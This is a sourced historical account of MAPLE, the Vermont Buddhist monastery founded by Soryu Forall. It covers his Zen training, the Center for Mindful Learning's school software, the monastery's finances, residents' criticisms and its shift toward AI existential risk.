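# The Monastic Academy for the Preservation of Life on Earth (MAPLE): its founding and history under Soryu Forall

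## Soryu Forall's training and the Center for Mindful Learning

The Monastic Academy for the Preservation of Life on Earth (MAPLE) is a residential Buddhist training community in Lowell, a small town in northern Vermont. Its founder and Head Teacher is Soryu Forall, an American who trained as a Zen monk in Japan. People who worry about artificial intelligence discuss MAPLE because its leaders say they are working on the same problem. *Monastic Academy*, its entry in Cause IQ's directory of American nonprofits, says that part of its purpose is to minimise existential risk, the risk of something that would end humanity or permanently ruin its future. In *The Monk Who Thinks the World Is Ending*, an article for The Atlantic, Annie Lowrey (2023) wrote that a number of important AI researchers think Forall's views matter. Others in the same circles think MAPLE does harm. In *The high control dynamics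 at MAPLE*, Kyle Hubbard (2026), who lived there for more than three years, called it a high-control group, one that governs its members' behaviour, information, thoughts and emotions. Trinley Goldenberg (2026), a resident for over five years, replied in *The Case for MAPLE* that it does badly needed work on existential risk that others neglect.

### From Williams College to Sogenji

Forall grew up in South Burlington, Vermont, under the name Teal Scott. Nearly everything on record about his youth comes from Forall himself, through interviews and the introductory notes to his podcast appearances. The fullest early account is Kathryn Flagg's Seven Days profile, *A Tech-Savvy Monk Is Taking Mindfulness to the Masses*. Much of the chronology depends on the profile's date, because it uses phrases such as "two years ago". It dates from 2013, probably the spring or early summer, since Flagg refers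 to a heart-disease study of November 2012 as last November's and cites school figures for 2012. She gives Forall's age as 36, which puts his birth in 1976 or 1977.

He did well at school but was unhappy there. A year into Williams College in Massachusetts, he left for Japan. He was 18, so this was about 1995. He told Flagg he wanted a place where he could "ask questions full time" and live among people who would expect him to find answers. He said he was not looking for a religion and, if anything, wanted to get away from unexamined belief.

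Hubbard gives a much darker account of the same years. He writes that Forall repeatedly told residents that from about age nine to nineteen, his purpose in life was to kill every human being, until he came to think that awakening all beings was better. Hubbard links to a recording in which, he says, Forall describes telling people this as a young man. Hubbard also remembers Forall naming CRISPR, a gene-editing technique, as the best means available to him. That can't be a true memory of adolescence, because Forall turned nineteen around 1996 and CRISPR became a gene-editing tool only in 2012. If the rest of the account is right, Forall changed his mind early in his time in Japan.

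The monastery was Sogenji, a three-hundred-year-old temple in Okayama. Its abbot, Shodo Harada, has taught many Westerners, including several who run Zen centres of their own. Sogenji belongs to the Rinzai school, one of the main branches of Japanese Zen. Rinzai training centres on the koan, a question or a fragment of an old story that cannot be solved by reasoning. The best known is "What is the sound of one hand?" The student holds the koan in mind through hours of meditation and brings an answer to the teacher in a private, usually very short interview. The teacher rejects the student's answers, often many times over, until one shows that the student has seen the point directly, and then the student moves on to the next koan.

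Hakuin, who revived Japanese Rinzai in the eighteenth century, asked three things of anyone attempting this method. *Monastic Academy for the Preservation of Life on Earth (MAPLE)*, a page on William & Mary's American Buddhism site, lists them as strong faith in oneself, doubt deep enough to make one give up on problem-solving, and the will to continue however long it takes. Under this method, the teacher alone judges whether a student has understood.

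### What the ordination authorises

Forall was ordained at Sogenji in 1998. William & Mary and *Soryu Forall*, Emerge's notes to a podcast interview with him, both give that date.

Zen has several ceremonies that English speakers call ordination, though the word suggests more than they confer. In the first, jukai, a person accepts the Buddhist precepts and receives a new name and a robe, or a small token of one. A further ceremony, tokudo, makes the person a monk or priest. Neither certifies any particular depth of insight or allows the new monk to appoint successors. To appoint them, he needs dharma transmission, his own teacher's recognition of him as an heir. In Rinzai this usually takes the form of inka shomei, a seal that a master gives to a student who has finished the koan curriculum. Monks without the seal also teach, some with their teacher's informal permission and others because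 people come to listen.

No published biography of Forall reports any such permission from Harada. William & Mary, Emerge and the Secular Buddhist Association's *Episode 227 :: Soryu Forall :: Center for Mindful Learning* all mention the ordination, but none specifies which ceremony it was or mentions the seal or any lesser permission. Notes introducing a teacher would normally include such a credential, so he probably does not hold it, though its omission is not proof. The timing also suggests that he does not, since he had spent at most three or four years in Japan by 1998 and the koan curriculum commonly takes more than a decade.

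No senior figure in the lineage is on record as having vouched for Forall, so his authority rests on his own experience and his students' confidence in him. Many respected teachers are in the same position.

Forall worried about Zen's ethics as well as its credentials. In the Emerge interview, he discusses a personal crisis that followed his learning of Japanese Zen's part in the atrocities of the Second World War. Many prominent Zen teachers had endorsed Japan's wars, and some had presented killing for the emperor as compatible with awakening. This posed a clear problem for a young man who had crossed the world to train in that tradition. If formally recognized masters could endorse massacres, then either they were not awakened or awakening does not make people good. Judging by the subjects Emerge lists, Forall's answer draws on the Buddhist eightfold path, which includes ethical conduct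 alongside meditation. He distinguishes "right" enlightenment from "wrong" and argues that powerful practices are dangerous without ethical training. The interview was friendly. The host was about to begin a silent retreat of some eighty days at the Monastic Academy and hoped the episode would explain why.

### India, China and a degree

After Japan, Forall explored other traditions. The Secular Buddhist Association lists Sariputta Boudh Vihar, an Ambedkarite monastery in South India; Hemis Gompa, a Tibetan Buddhist monastery of the Kagyu school in the far north of India; and Xue Feng Si, a monastery in eastern China of the Chan school, from which Zen descends. It also says he took part in several Lakota ceremonies. Seven Days gives a different list, which includes Israel and a Hindu ashram in South India but not the Ambedkarite monastery or China. Israel and the ashram may have been additional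 stops, or the reporter may have mistaken the Ambedkarite monastery for a Hindu ashram.

MAPLE names Ambedkar Buddhism and Rinzai Zen as its chief inspirations. B. R. Ambedkar, the jurist who led the drafting of India's constitution, came from a caste that Hindu society treated as untouchable. He announced in 1935 that he would leave Hinduism, and in 1956 he became a Buddhist together with several hundred thousand followers. His Buddhism is largely a programme of social reform. According to William & Mary, he regarded karma and rebirth as superstition, found the traditional teaching on suffering too bleak to give his people hope, and redefined nirvana as a society free of poverty and discrimination. The same page states that the movement rejects monasticism altogether, but this goes too far, since it also describes Forall as serving as head monk in an Ambedkarite monastery. Ambedkar wanted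 monks who would work for society, and Forall's next step fits that idea rather well.

Emerge credits him with a decade of intensive monastic training, which the dates only just allow. William & Mary dates his return to Vermont to 2008, about thirteen years after he left for Japan. At some point he also went back to Williams and finished a degree in economics, with a focus on environmental science.

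### Mindfulness software for schools

Back in Vermont, Forall set out to bring meditation into schools, hoping to make them happier than the one he remembered. At first he visited classrooms in person, but the practice stopped when he left. So the Center for Mindful Learning (CML), the nonprofit he founded in Burlington, built software that could lead the sessions without him.

Seven Days reported that by 2013 CML had spent two years and $200,000 on the program. The money came from grants, donations and the 1440 Foundation, which the newspaper describes as an educational organisation. The lessons taught three skills: focus, exploration and welcoming challenges. Each class spent five minutes a day on them. In a recording, a woman told the children to straighten up as they breathed in and settle down as they breathed out. Forall then introduced the lesson, often with a story from his own school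 days.

Alison Novak watched one of these sessions in a Burlington fifth grade for the parenting magazine Kids VT. The children turned their heads towards any sound they heard, then relaxed with their palms open and let the sounds come to them. One boy told her he usually tried to ignore distracting noises but would now try listening to them and letting them go. Forall gave adults much the same advice. Flagg's profile opens with Forall at a hospital bedside, coaching a woman with a brain injury through painful Botox injections by telling her to let the discomfort come and go. He also lay in a scanner for University of Vermont researchers studying how experienced meditators handle pain.

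Shinzen Young, an American meditation teacher then based in Vermont, collaborated closely with Forall. The Secular Buddhist Association says Forall helped Young develop and teach mindfulness methods. Young's secular system, Unified Mindfulness, trains concentration, sensory clarity and equanimity, and CML's three skills look much like these, put in words a child could follow. Hubbard writes that Young also helped found MAPLE and ordained most of its lay ordainees, before a break that ended all formal ties.

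Schools paid $50 per classroom a year. At that price, CML would have needed 4,000 annual subscriptions to recover its development costs, so the programme depended on donors from the start. The finished curriculum, Modern Mindfulness, had nine weeklong lessons. By the time of Novak's article, about 80 Vermont teachers had taken CML's training over two years, and sixteen teachers at one elementary school in Winooski were using the software.

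CML's best evidence came from Smilie Memorial School in Bolton, which takes children from pre-kindergarten to fourth grade. Teachers there sent pupils to the office for disciplinary reasons 78 times over six months of the 2010 school year and 13 times over the same period in 2012, a fall of 83 per cent. The principal, Mary Woodruff, thought the software was worth more than its price. One parent wrote to her about a five-year-old who got frustrated when he couldn't ride a bicycle, then stopped, took a long breath and explained that he was doing mindfulness.

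The drop is large enough to deserve attention, but results from one school with no comparison group cannot show what caused it. Referrals at a small school can fall sharply when three or four pupils leave or when a principal changes the rules for sending children to the office. The year with 78 referrals may have been unusually bad, in which case the number would probably have fallen anyway. The teachers who decided which misbehaviour merited a referral also ran the exercises, and they had chosen unanimously to continue the pilot. To isolate the software's effect, CML would have needed data from similar schools that did not use it over the same months, ideally with a lottery to decide which schools got it first.

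The timing is another reason the 83 per cent fall in referrals does not measure the software's effect. Forall began leading sessions at Smilie in the spring of 2012 and brought the software that autumn. The baseline is therefore well over a year older than the programme, and Seven Days gives no figure for 2011. CML's program director, Lindsay Foreman, told Kids VT that referrals fell by half after six months. If her count also ended at 13, there were about 26 referrals just before the pilot, and four fifths of the fall from 78 had happened before it began. She may have been using different months or a different definition.

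### When did it start?

Published accounts date MAPLE's beginning anywhere from 2008 to about 2013. One paragraph of William & Mary's account has Forall creating MAPLE in 2008, on his return to Vermont, and another dates the community's start in Lowell to 2011. The 2008 date plausibly marks the start of his work in Vermont, but nothing else on record points to an organisation or a residential community that year.

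The nonprofit was founded in 2011. *Center for Mindful Learning Inc*, a listing on the charity-lookup site 501c3lookup, gives the date as September of that year, in care of Teal Scott. Cause IQ also gives 2011 and, under the same tax number, lists the Monastic Academy and the Center for Mindful Learning as two names for one organization. Seven Days supports this date too, placing the founding two years before the spring of 2013. When Hubbard writes in 2026 that MAPLE has existed for over fifteen years, he is presumably counting from the nonprofit's beginnings in 2010 or 2011, whether or not anyone was yet living together as a monastery.

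Lowrey wrote in 2023 that Forall had founded the monastery a decade earlier, and about 2013 is the most likely date for the residential community. Flagg's 2013 profile places CML in the Friends Meeting House in Burlington and does not mention a monastery. *Center For Mindful Learning*, a page by the Frederick Lenz Foundation, which funds American Buddhist groups, describes the Monastic Academy as a CML programme with residents, a five o'clock wake-up and a monthly silent retreat. It gives an address in Johnson, Vermont, as does *Center for Mindful Learning*, a profile on the nonprofit jobs site Idealist, which CML joined in January 2015. The charity listings print the Lowell address beside the 2011 date, which may be why William & Mary placed the community in Lowell several years too early.

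## The community in Lowell, its daily life and its sister sites

### From Burlington to Page Road

For two decades, Shinzen Young's students had asked him where they could do a long retreat in his method, but he had never managed to run one for more than a month. Young announced on his website that Forall was planning a monastery in Burlington for such retreats. An accompanying message from CML described a nine-month course led by Forall, with guest appearances by Young. Ordinary days would be as demanding as those on Young's retreats, and one week a month would be harder. CML hoped to open in July 2013 but still needed funding.

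It must have opened close to that date. The Center for Mindful Learning's *The Monastic Academy Hosts Visitor Weekends for Meditation & Leadership Training Program* (2016) reports that by May 2016 the residency had been running for over three years and dozens of people had gone through it. The Foundation for Intentional Community's *MAPLE*, an entry in a directory of communal living projects, gives January 2016 as the date members moved in together, which is too late if dozens had already gone through the residency by that spring.

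Peter Park, then the executive director, told Meghan Wayland of the Barton Chronicle in mid-2020 that the nine-month intensives had grown into a longer residency, and that the academy had been in Burlington and Johnson before it moved to Lowell. It was still in Johnson when CML issued its 2016 press release.

Residents took over much of the office work in these years. CML's salaries fell from $91,672 in 2013 to $9,994 in 2015, according to Suozzo's *Vermont Nonprofit Navigator*, a Seven Days database of tax filings, though its total spending was about $200,000 in both years. CML paid two executive directors in 2013. In 2015 the only officer or director it paid was Forall, who received $5,500.

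CML bought the property at 751 Page Road, Lowell, in 2017. Its tax return for that year, which the website Civic Intelligence reproduces in *Center for Mindful Learning Inc*, lists the land at $250,440 and the buildings at $906,810. CML owed $1,139,050 on mortgages at the end of the year, so it had borrowed nearly the whole cost.

CML remains the legal entity. Its tax return for 2024, which appears in Civic Intelligence's *Center for Mindful Learning Inc*, uses the old name, "doing business as" Monastic Academy. Forall signed the return as president under the name Teal Scott.

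### The site and the people on it

The tax returns and the directory entry list the site at 123 acres. Hubbard gives 100 acres, presumably a round number. Photographs in his letter show a main hall, a dormitory and two zendos, or meditation halls. The property also has small cabins for solitary retreats, which guests were using by 2017. The Foundation for Intentional Community also lists a library, a large kitchen, a garden and a pond or pool for swimming. Solar panels provide up to a third of the energy, and the community grows up to a third of its food.

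CML has spent a good deal on construction. The recorded cost of its buildings rose from $0.9 million in 2017 to $1.3 million in 2020 and $2.1 million in 2024.

Hubbard remembers about thirty people in residence when he arrived in May 2020. Park told Wayland a few weeks later that there were 15 residents and five apprentices, who come for a few months. Hubbard may also have been counting guests and other people on the land. The undated directory entry gives 25 members.

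The William & Mary count, also undated, is Forall, nine residents and ten "villagers". In its 2020 return, CML offered guests the chance of "making a new life in our village", so the villagers are probably people who live in the community without doing the full training. This count is probably later than Park's, because it accompanies a description of a residency for AI work. If so, the total stayed at about twenty while the number in full training dropped.

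Park described participants as mainly in their twenties and thirties, and thought this was because people that age have fewer children and mortgages to tie them down. Hubbard says that many hundreds of people have spent months or years at MAPLE since it began. But he counts only about 35 residents during his own three and a half years there, so most of those hundreds must have been apprentices or guests.

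### A month of training

Residents train in a monthly cycle. They combine work with meditation for three weeks, which MAPLE calls responsibility weeks, and spend the fourth week in silent retreat.

Under the 2020 timetable that Park gave Wayland, chanting began at 4:40 in the morning and meditation ran from 5:30 to 6:30. Breakfast was at 7:30 and lunch at 12:30, and residents meditated again from 7:00 to 8:30 in the evening. They also had an hour of silent exercise. People could choose a run, qigong or anything else that got them into their bodies, according to Seishin, who taught at MAPLE's Canadian branch and spoke in *The Monastic Academy w/ Seishin*, a Voices with Vervaeke podcast interview that seems to date from 2021.

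The Frederick Lenz Foundation puts formal practice during the Johnson period at more than 2,000 hours a year. Twelve retreat weeks at twelve hours a day would account for about half of that. The rest would require about four hours each ordinary working day, while the 2020 timetable has two and a half hours of sitting and some chanting. Either the earlier schedule was heavier or the foundation's figure is too high.

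Between sittings, residents cook, clean and chop wood, as in any monastery, but they also do the work of a small company. Hubbard lists accounting, marketing, fundraising and admissions among their jobs. Daniel Thorson, a staff member, told Wayland that he shared responsibility for fundraising, outreach, building projects and stocking the kitchen. William & Mary quotes MAPLE describing its culture as "part growing non-profit and part startup". In 2020 CML reported two employees and 38 volunteers.

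MAPLE has also used practices not found in Japanese monasteries. One is circling, a form of group conversation in which people tell each other what they notice and feel as they talk. Seishin also mentioned focusing, which trains attention to bodily feeling, and Internal Family Systems, a therapy that treats the mind as a set of parts. She said the therapeutic methods were recent additions, meant to remove emotional obstacles to meditation. She named Thorson as one of the main people developing the curriculum.

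During retreat week the community is silent and meditates for most of the day. Hubbard says Forall gives a talk each evening and sees each participant alone about once a day to discuss their meditation. These interviews have the same form as the private meetings in which a Rinzai teacher tests a student on a koan. They also continue outside retreats. According to the 2016 press release, residents would have one every day.

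Residents get one day off a week and another 20 days a year. According to William & Mary, they may also skip one retreat a year and spend up to a week on retreat at another centre.

Some residents also choose a solitary retreat of one to three months. Hubbard did two, one of 39 days and one of 77. A person on solitary retreat lives in a cabin with a bed and a meditation cushion, and others leave food without making contact. The retreatant sits in meditation for ten to fourteen hours a day. About four times a week, the retreatant talks with Forall for one to twenty minutes, and no one else speaks to them. Hubbard estimates that three to eight people a year do this, perhaps a quarter of the residents. He and other former residents have serious complaints about these retreats, and about sleep and workload.

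Thorson's solitary retreat made MAPLE briefly famous. It lasted 75 days, from mid-March to the end of May 2020, and he missed the first wave of the pandemic. This was probably the long retreat he was about to begin when he interviewed Forall for his podcast, Emerge. When he came out, he tweeted "Did I miss anything?" The New York Times and then other news outlets picked up the story, and people online accused him of being privileged and oblivious. He told Wayland that he had warned the community about the virus before he went in. Park also spent 75 days in silence at around the same time, but received no press coverage.

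### Ways to stay, and what they cost

In 2016, residents committed to at least a year and paid a one-time training fee of $6,000, with financial aid for those who needed it. They received a room, food and a monthly stipend. MAPLE seems to have dropped the fee since then. William & Mary says that people in training pay nothing but are encouraged to give what they think the experience was worth. CML reported $14,800 from its training programme in 2017 and $31,750 in 2020, but its 2024 return has no line for this income.

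People have usually joined MAPLE as apprentices. HappyCow, a vegan food guide that lists MAPLE for its two vegan meals a day, gives the length of an apprenticeship as two to three months. One HappyCow reviewer apprenticed for two months in Vermont and three in California before becoming a resident at both places.

Stewards do mostly physical work. According to the Monastic Academy's application form, they join a buildings and grounds team that cooks, cleans, does laundry and clears trails, and they must follow the full schedule. The Academy prefers people who have already sat a week-long retreat and asks applicants to consider whether they could live under "a revered teacher". It calls applicants apprentices in several places on the form, so the stewardship may be the old apprenticeship under a new name. William & Mary uses "steward" for anyone in the training residency.

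Coworking guests keep their own jobs. They meditate twice a day, use MAPLE's offices and internet connection, and pay for their stay. Two remote workers did this for more than two months in 2017. Other visitors come for a retreat or for a morning of chanting and breakfast. In 2020, the morning visit was by donation.

The terms are less clear for AI residents, who work on AI systems meant to benefit humanity. William & Mary lists a monthly cost of $1,500 to $2,500, which "includes a living stipend and housing". Because a fee that includes a stipend makes little sense, the amount may be what it costs to support one resident, whoever pays. But the Foundation for Intentional Community gives $2,500 as MAPLE's regular fee, which suggests that at least some people pay it themselves. AI residents attend the morning and evening sessions and can get mentoring from people with doctorates in AI, sometimes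 for an extra charge.

### Money

CML's income roughly quadrupled between 2016 and 2020. It has taken in more than it spent every year since 2013.

| Year | Revenue | Of which contributions and grants | Expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | $292,000 | $263,000 | $201,000 |
| 2014 | $222,000 | $178,000 | $193,000 |
| 2015 | $292,000 | $228,000 | $201,000 |
| 2016 | $280,000 | $205,000 | $203,000 |
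| 2017 | $455,000 | $367,000 | $306,000 |
| 2018 | $770,000 | $643,000 | $362,000 |
| 2019 | $587,000 | $407,000 | $413,000 |
| 2020 | $1,101,000 | $889,000 | $526,000 |
| 2021 | $991,000 | $757,000 | $463,000 |
| 2022 | $993,000 | $823,000 | $600,000 |
| 2023 | $650,000 | $543,000 | $599,000 |
| 2024 | $844,000 | $747,000 | $593,000 |

The returns show that donors provide far more income than guests, though William & Mary names guests first among the sources. Guests brought in $67,973 in 2017. For 2020, two parts of the return in Civic Intelligence's *Center for Mindful Learning Inc* give different totals for guest income, $113,583 and $163,583. By 2024, it had fallen to $39,792, under 5 per cent of revenue.

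Hubbard writes that a handful of large donors, some of them residents, provide most of the money. The tax returns support his claim about large donors. To decide whether a charity has broad public support, the US tax authority disregards whatever a private donor gives beyond 2 per cent of the charity's total support over five years. For MAPLE, that limit was about $76,000 per donor for 2020 to 2024. The amounts above it made up $2.2 million of the $3.8 million in contributions, or 59 per cent, up from 39 per cent for 2013 to 2017.

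The grant database Grantable lists some of CML's funders for 2020 to 2024 on its page *Center for Mindful Learning Inc*. The largest is the Tan Teo Charitable Foundation, which gave $432,000 in five grants. Its founder, Chade-Meng Tan, is a former Google engineer who wrote a book on Buddhism with Forall. Founders Pledge, through which entrepreneurs give to charity, made one grant of $295,000 in 2022. A Morgan Stanley fund gave $200,000 and Vanguard Charitable gave $53,000, but both distribute money at their clients' suggestion, so the original donors are unknown. The grants Grantable lists total about $1 million, just over a quarter of the contributions CML received in those years.

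Residents raise money too. The steward application says they may have to ask friends and family for donations as part of their leadership training. Hubbard recalls such fundraising sessions two or three times a year and says they were compulsory for most or all of the community.

CML spends little of its income on pay. Forall's salary was $12,000 in 2017 and $40,000 in both 2020 and 2024. The executive director, Andrew Becker, earned $38,208 in 2024, and CML spent $15,053 on stipends and education that year. CML has also borrowed from its officers, directors or others close to it. It owed them almost $400,000 at the start of 2020 and $75,000 at the end of 2024. Its net assets grew from $1,117 in 2012 to $2.9 million at the end of 2024, most of it in land and buildings.

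### Oak, Willow and Dharma Gates

MAPLE was the first of three monasteries in a network called CEDAR, the Community for the Experience and Development of Awakening and Responsibility. The others were Oak in California and Willow in Canada. Seishin called the Vermont monastery the parent organisation and said there were plans for many more centres, which would not all have to be Buddhist.

Oak was in the San Francisco Bay Area, and its name stood for the Organization for Awakening and Kindness. CML announced in 2016 that it had raised over $1.5 million for a centre there, aimed at entrepreneurs and startups. That money never appeared in its accounts as donations. CML received a total of $1.24 million in contributions from 2013 to 2017, and it ended 2016 with total assets of $288,253. The $1.5 million may have been pledges, or money that someone else held.

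CML reported acquiring a San Francisco location in 2017. It probably rented the space, since the value of the land on its books has not changed since that year. Oak seems to have opened in 2018 or 2019. In 2019 the Lenz Foundation gave $15,000 towards establishing it, and in 2021 Seishin described it as two or three years old. A commenter in an online discussion of the two centres wrote that Oak shut down in March 2021 and that its teacher later left the organisation.

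Willow opened in 2020 with Seishin as teacher and executive director. The Monastic Academy's *Willow Three Month Intensive* advertised five places on a residential "experiment" starting in August, presumably that year, with the possibility of staying for a year or more. The programme combined meditation with relational practice, emotional healing and ethics. Willow was probably a separate legal body, because CML reported no office outside the United States in 2020.

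It isn't clear whether Willow still runs. CML told the tax authority in 2024 that it had local chapters, branches or affiliates, which could refer to Willow or be an answer carried over from earlier years. William & Mary lists Willow as a current location, but it also lists Oak.

Dharma Gates, an organisation that introduces young adults to intensive meditation, shared MAPLE's address at some point. Middlebury's *Community Connections*, a college list of spiritual resources, lists "Dharma Gates/MAPLE Monastic Academy" in a single entry at 751 Page Road. The shared address is only weak evidence of a closer tie, and CML reported no related organisations in 2017, 2020 or 2024, so Dharma Gates was probably a guest or partner of MAPLE rather than a branch.

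### The Mobile Monastery

In March 2026 the Monastic Academy (2026) announced the launch of the Mobile Monastery, a small team of trainees who would tour the United States teaching meditation, leadership, mindful movement and relational practices. That month's stops were Boston and Shutesbury in Massachusetts, Lowell, and Montreal. The tour was inspired by the Chautauquas, travelling programmes of lectures and entertainment that were popular in rural America a century ago, and its website uses the name Chautauqua.

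William & Mary describes Chautauqua as a separate community, a mobile monastery whose teachers trained at MAPLE and then added other spiritual teachings. The invitation to the Lowell event makes the separation less clear. It first refers to the Monastic Academy as "they", a group who train in Buddhist and Native traditions, and then presents it as the host, welcoming visitors to "our facility".

The tour was also not entirely new in 2026. The commenter who reported Oak's closure wrote that Oak's acting director had since spent much of a year working with the Monastic Academy's mobile tour and recruiting for the academy. Chautauqua may have begun as a project of former trainees that MAPLE later adopted, or MAPLE may have run it from the start. By March 2026, MAPLE was presenting it as its own, and a MAPLE representative, Maitri Huffaker, was the press contact.

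## How the name and mission moved from mindfulness to AI

In 2013 the Center for Mindful Learning (CML) was trying to make classrooms calmer. In 2026 the same nonprofit invited people in Lowell to visit a monastery whose residents, MAPLE told them, "work to address AI existential risk". Its purpose changed gradually, and only the shift to AI has a reasonably firm date.

### From schoolchildren to awakened leaders

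CML began to talk about leadership once it had residents as well as software. Its 2016 press release advertised training in meditation and leadership, and it wanted its California centre to attract entrepreneurs. Forall's biography in The Integral Stage's podcast interview, *THE SOUL OF A.I. #1 "Cyborgregores & Artificial Wisdom" w/ Soryu Forall*, ends by saying he devotes his life to "creating the next generation of awakened leaders". The biography links leadership with social causes more than with business. It says that in India Forall led peaceful protests against the caste system and helped to raise thirty boys. It never mentions AI, the subject of the interview, so it probably predates the interview.

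Hubbard similarly writes that MAPLE used to present itself as a "vow accelerator". In this Buddhist usage, a vow is a person's purpose in life, and people came to MAPLE to find theirs, grow up, and leave to pursue it. A monastery run this way doesn't need its own plan for any particular problem, because each of its graduates will have one.

### The preservation of life on Earth

The full name came later. CML used the shorter "Monastic Academy" in its 2016 press release, and Lowrey gave the full name in The Atlantic in 2023. The exact date of the change is unclear, but a likely time is around 2018 or 2019, when Oak opened in California. CML may have chosen the names Maple, Oak and Willow as a set, since all three are trees and Oak was also an acronym. If so, "Preservation of Life on Earth" was chosen partly so that the initials would spell a tree Vermont is known for.

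MAPLE's reason for the choice does not seem to be on record, but the phrase fits what Forall was teaching. In October 2020 he told five young professionals on a three-day retreat at Oak, most of them new to meditation, that they were "part of the machine that's destroying life on earth", according to a recording that Hubbard links to. In the passages Hubbard quotes, the machine is modern society as a whole. Hubbard also writes that Forall's lectures to residents covered subjects including climate change, the extinction of species and the collapse of society, and spent more time on AI each year.

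AI was not yet the main worry in early 2022. Around then, Shinzen Young pressed Forall to talk to trainees less often about catastrophe. The catastrophes Hubbard remembers him naming were societal collapse, climate change and nuclear war.

In the spring of 2023, Forall narrowed MAPLE's work to AI and to creating a superintelligence that would "turn the world into a monastery", according to Hubbard, who was living there at the time. Hubbard writes that Forall decided this suddenly and alone, and that some residents and leaders objected to both the goal and the way he had set it. ChatGPT had come out a few months earlier, which may help explain the timing.

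Hubbard says MAPLE also has ambitions to become the next world religion, lead an emerging world government with its own military, and open 500 monasteries within fifty years. He complains that people used to learn of these plans only after moving in, but concedes that MAPLE has since become more open. It now publicly calls itself a collective that is "replacing the global suicide cult", its term for mainstream society.

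### How MAPLE describes itself now

MAPLE still words its purpose differently for different readers. In its application form for stewards, it looks for people so troubled by existential risk that they want to do something about it now, and for natural leaders who have already achieved a lot and can see that it isn't enough. The form does not mention AI. It is also undated, so it doesn't establish whether the broader wording came before the narrower one.

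The Monastic Academy also did not mention AI by name when it announced the Mobile Monastery in March 2026. It described a community that could resolve "the crises of the digital age", with a mission to "scale wisdom and compassion through emerging technologies". Its ultimate aim was a society in which all beings can walk the path to enlightenment.

The invitation to the Lowell event on the same tour is the one that mentions AI, but MAPLE put nothing about AI on the day's programme. Visitors could chant, meditate, improvise movement, spend time in nature and attend a leadership session on becoming more "trustworthy" through wisdom, love and power.

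Trustworthiness connects the leadership training to the AI work. Developmental Spaces, an online directory of communities for personal growth, describes MAPLE as trying to build trustworthy systems for human and artificial intelligence. If MAPLE believes that AI is dangerous mainly because the people making it can't be trusted with it, then it makes sense to schedule leadership sessions as AI safety work.

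### The case for a monastery

The longer argument for this belief starts with a puzzle. Almost nobody wants AI to end the human species, but many of the people building it think it might, and they keep building it. Better information alone does not seem to stop them.

Goldenberg, who was MAPLE's head of operations for a time, thinks a "fundamental bias" in the mind keeps existential risk going and that the people who work on such risks neglect it. Goldenberg met those people through the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Bay Area nonprofit that ran workshops on clear thinking. CFAR belonged to the rationalist community, a loose network of people who try to reason better and who were early to worry about AI. Rationalists had argued for years that ordinary cognitive biases distort people's judgement of catastrophic risks. Goldenberg thinks they were partly right, but that their essays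 and workshops did not go deep enough. Goldenberg believes that the spiritual attainment cultivated in monasteries, especially Buddhist ones, does go deep enough, and concludes that the world needs a new monastery for the problems of this age, including AI.

In *Briefly on MAPLE, and the broader community* (2025), a former resident who writes as Herschel explains why one might expect a monastery to produce the right people. Herschel lived at MAPLE from 2019 to 2021, returned for six months in 2022 and worked for it remotely in 2023. Herschel writes that societies have invented monasticism independently at least three times, with robes, chanting and vows of poverty. Most monks remain ordinary, but a fairly steady minority become what Herschel calls saints, people whose virtue is obvious even to those from another culture. The existing traditions are conservative and predate modern technology.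 Herschel describes MAPLE's thesis as the idea that it can train saints who understand existential risk. Such people might resist incentives that everyone else gives in to, and find a way out that others could follow.

According to Developmental Spaces, MAPLE mostly uses the Daśabhūmika Sutra to assess students' progress. This Mahayana Buddhist text divides the path to Buddhahood into ten stages, and progress along it means working for the liberation of all beings as well as changing oneself.

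Under the theory, contemplatives also have something to offer engineers. In an online discussion, a commenter defending MAPLE described mathematicians who had promising ideas for aligning AI (making it pursue the goals people intend) but were themselves confused about what is good. Even a perfectly obedient AI is of little help if nobody knows what to ask of it. On this account, MAPLE exists to help people work out what to ask.

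The weakest step in the argument is from training to trustworthiness. The Zen masters who endorsed Japan's wars had completed the training. Forall's remedy of teaching ethics alongside meditation is sensible, but Buddhist monasteries had ethical precepts in the 1930s too. One person who replied to Herschel also doubted that the saints were good evidence. Religion shaped both the monks and the public's idea of virtue, so we would expect the public to find some monks virtuous.

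Good character may not be enough. The head of an AI company who stops work out of conscience can lose the lead to a competitor who doesn't. To change the outcome, MAPLE would have to reach a large share of the people competing to build AI or alter the rules they compete under.

### Could monks influence anything?

The sharpest objection to Herschel's post was about this gap. A commenter wrote that "inward-looking stuff at a monastery" does not save the world, and that this should have been obvious from the start. The commenter added that people who inspire others have rarely come out of a school for doing so. Even if MAPLE did produce unusually virtuous people who cared about AI, the commenter argued, they would not be famous, powerful or especially skilled, so it was unclear how they would have an outsized effect on anything.

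Herschel disputed the claim about schools, noting that many religious leaders trained in established institutions and that musicians get coaching in how to perform. Herschel then listed three possible routes to influence. Enlightened people might use their wisdom to solve technical alignment, which Herschel called mostly silly. They might spread their wisdom through the technology industry and purify its culture from within, which Herschel considered unlikely, but less so than the first route. Or they might "somehow" resolve the incentives behind the AI race. Herschel was trying to state the plan fairly without endorsing it, and conceded most of the objection to it by saying "somehow" instead of explaining how the third route would work.

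A former AI fellow at MAPLE gave a better answer in the same thread. In the fellow's view, MAPLE is designing a religion that powerful people will want, so its monks don't need to become powerful themselves. The likely converts are "cyborgs", people who build AI so thoroughly into their work and thinking that they become far more capable than everyone else. The fellow expects them to be isolated and confused too, as machines come to know them better than their friends do and older sources of meaning stop helping. If AI takes over human roles gradually, there will be time to offer the cyborgs a trustworthy religion, and how kind they are will matter a great deal. The fellow said this was a personal interpretation and wished for tests that could prove the underlying claims wrong.

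This is at least a possible route, since religions have changed how powerful people behave and a small group can start one. But it depends on AI developing slowly enough for a religion to spread, and on lonely technologists choosing this one over the alternatives. Herschel doubts the whole approach because most religious revivals and cultural movements of the past two centuries gave their members a few decades of fervour and achieved little else. MAPLE often cites the Quakers' part in abolishing slavery, but Herschel suspects that economic change mattered more, and sees no plausible way for MAPLE to succeed in the time available.

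The size of the stakes also affects how much hardship a community will accept. Herschel compared MAPLE's training to that of special forces, which leaves members traumatised, yet most people don't call it unacceptable. A commenter called this the reasoning of "Pascal's abuser", who excuses plain harm by pointing to a tiny chance of saving the world. Herschel granted that this might be a hole in the argument and suggested a better comparison with founding a startup or training as a classical musician, where people knowingly risk burnout for a small chance of a very large reward. Herschel noted that MAPLE does not tell people that some psychological damage is the usual result.

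### What the turn to AI consisted of

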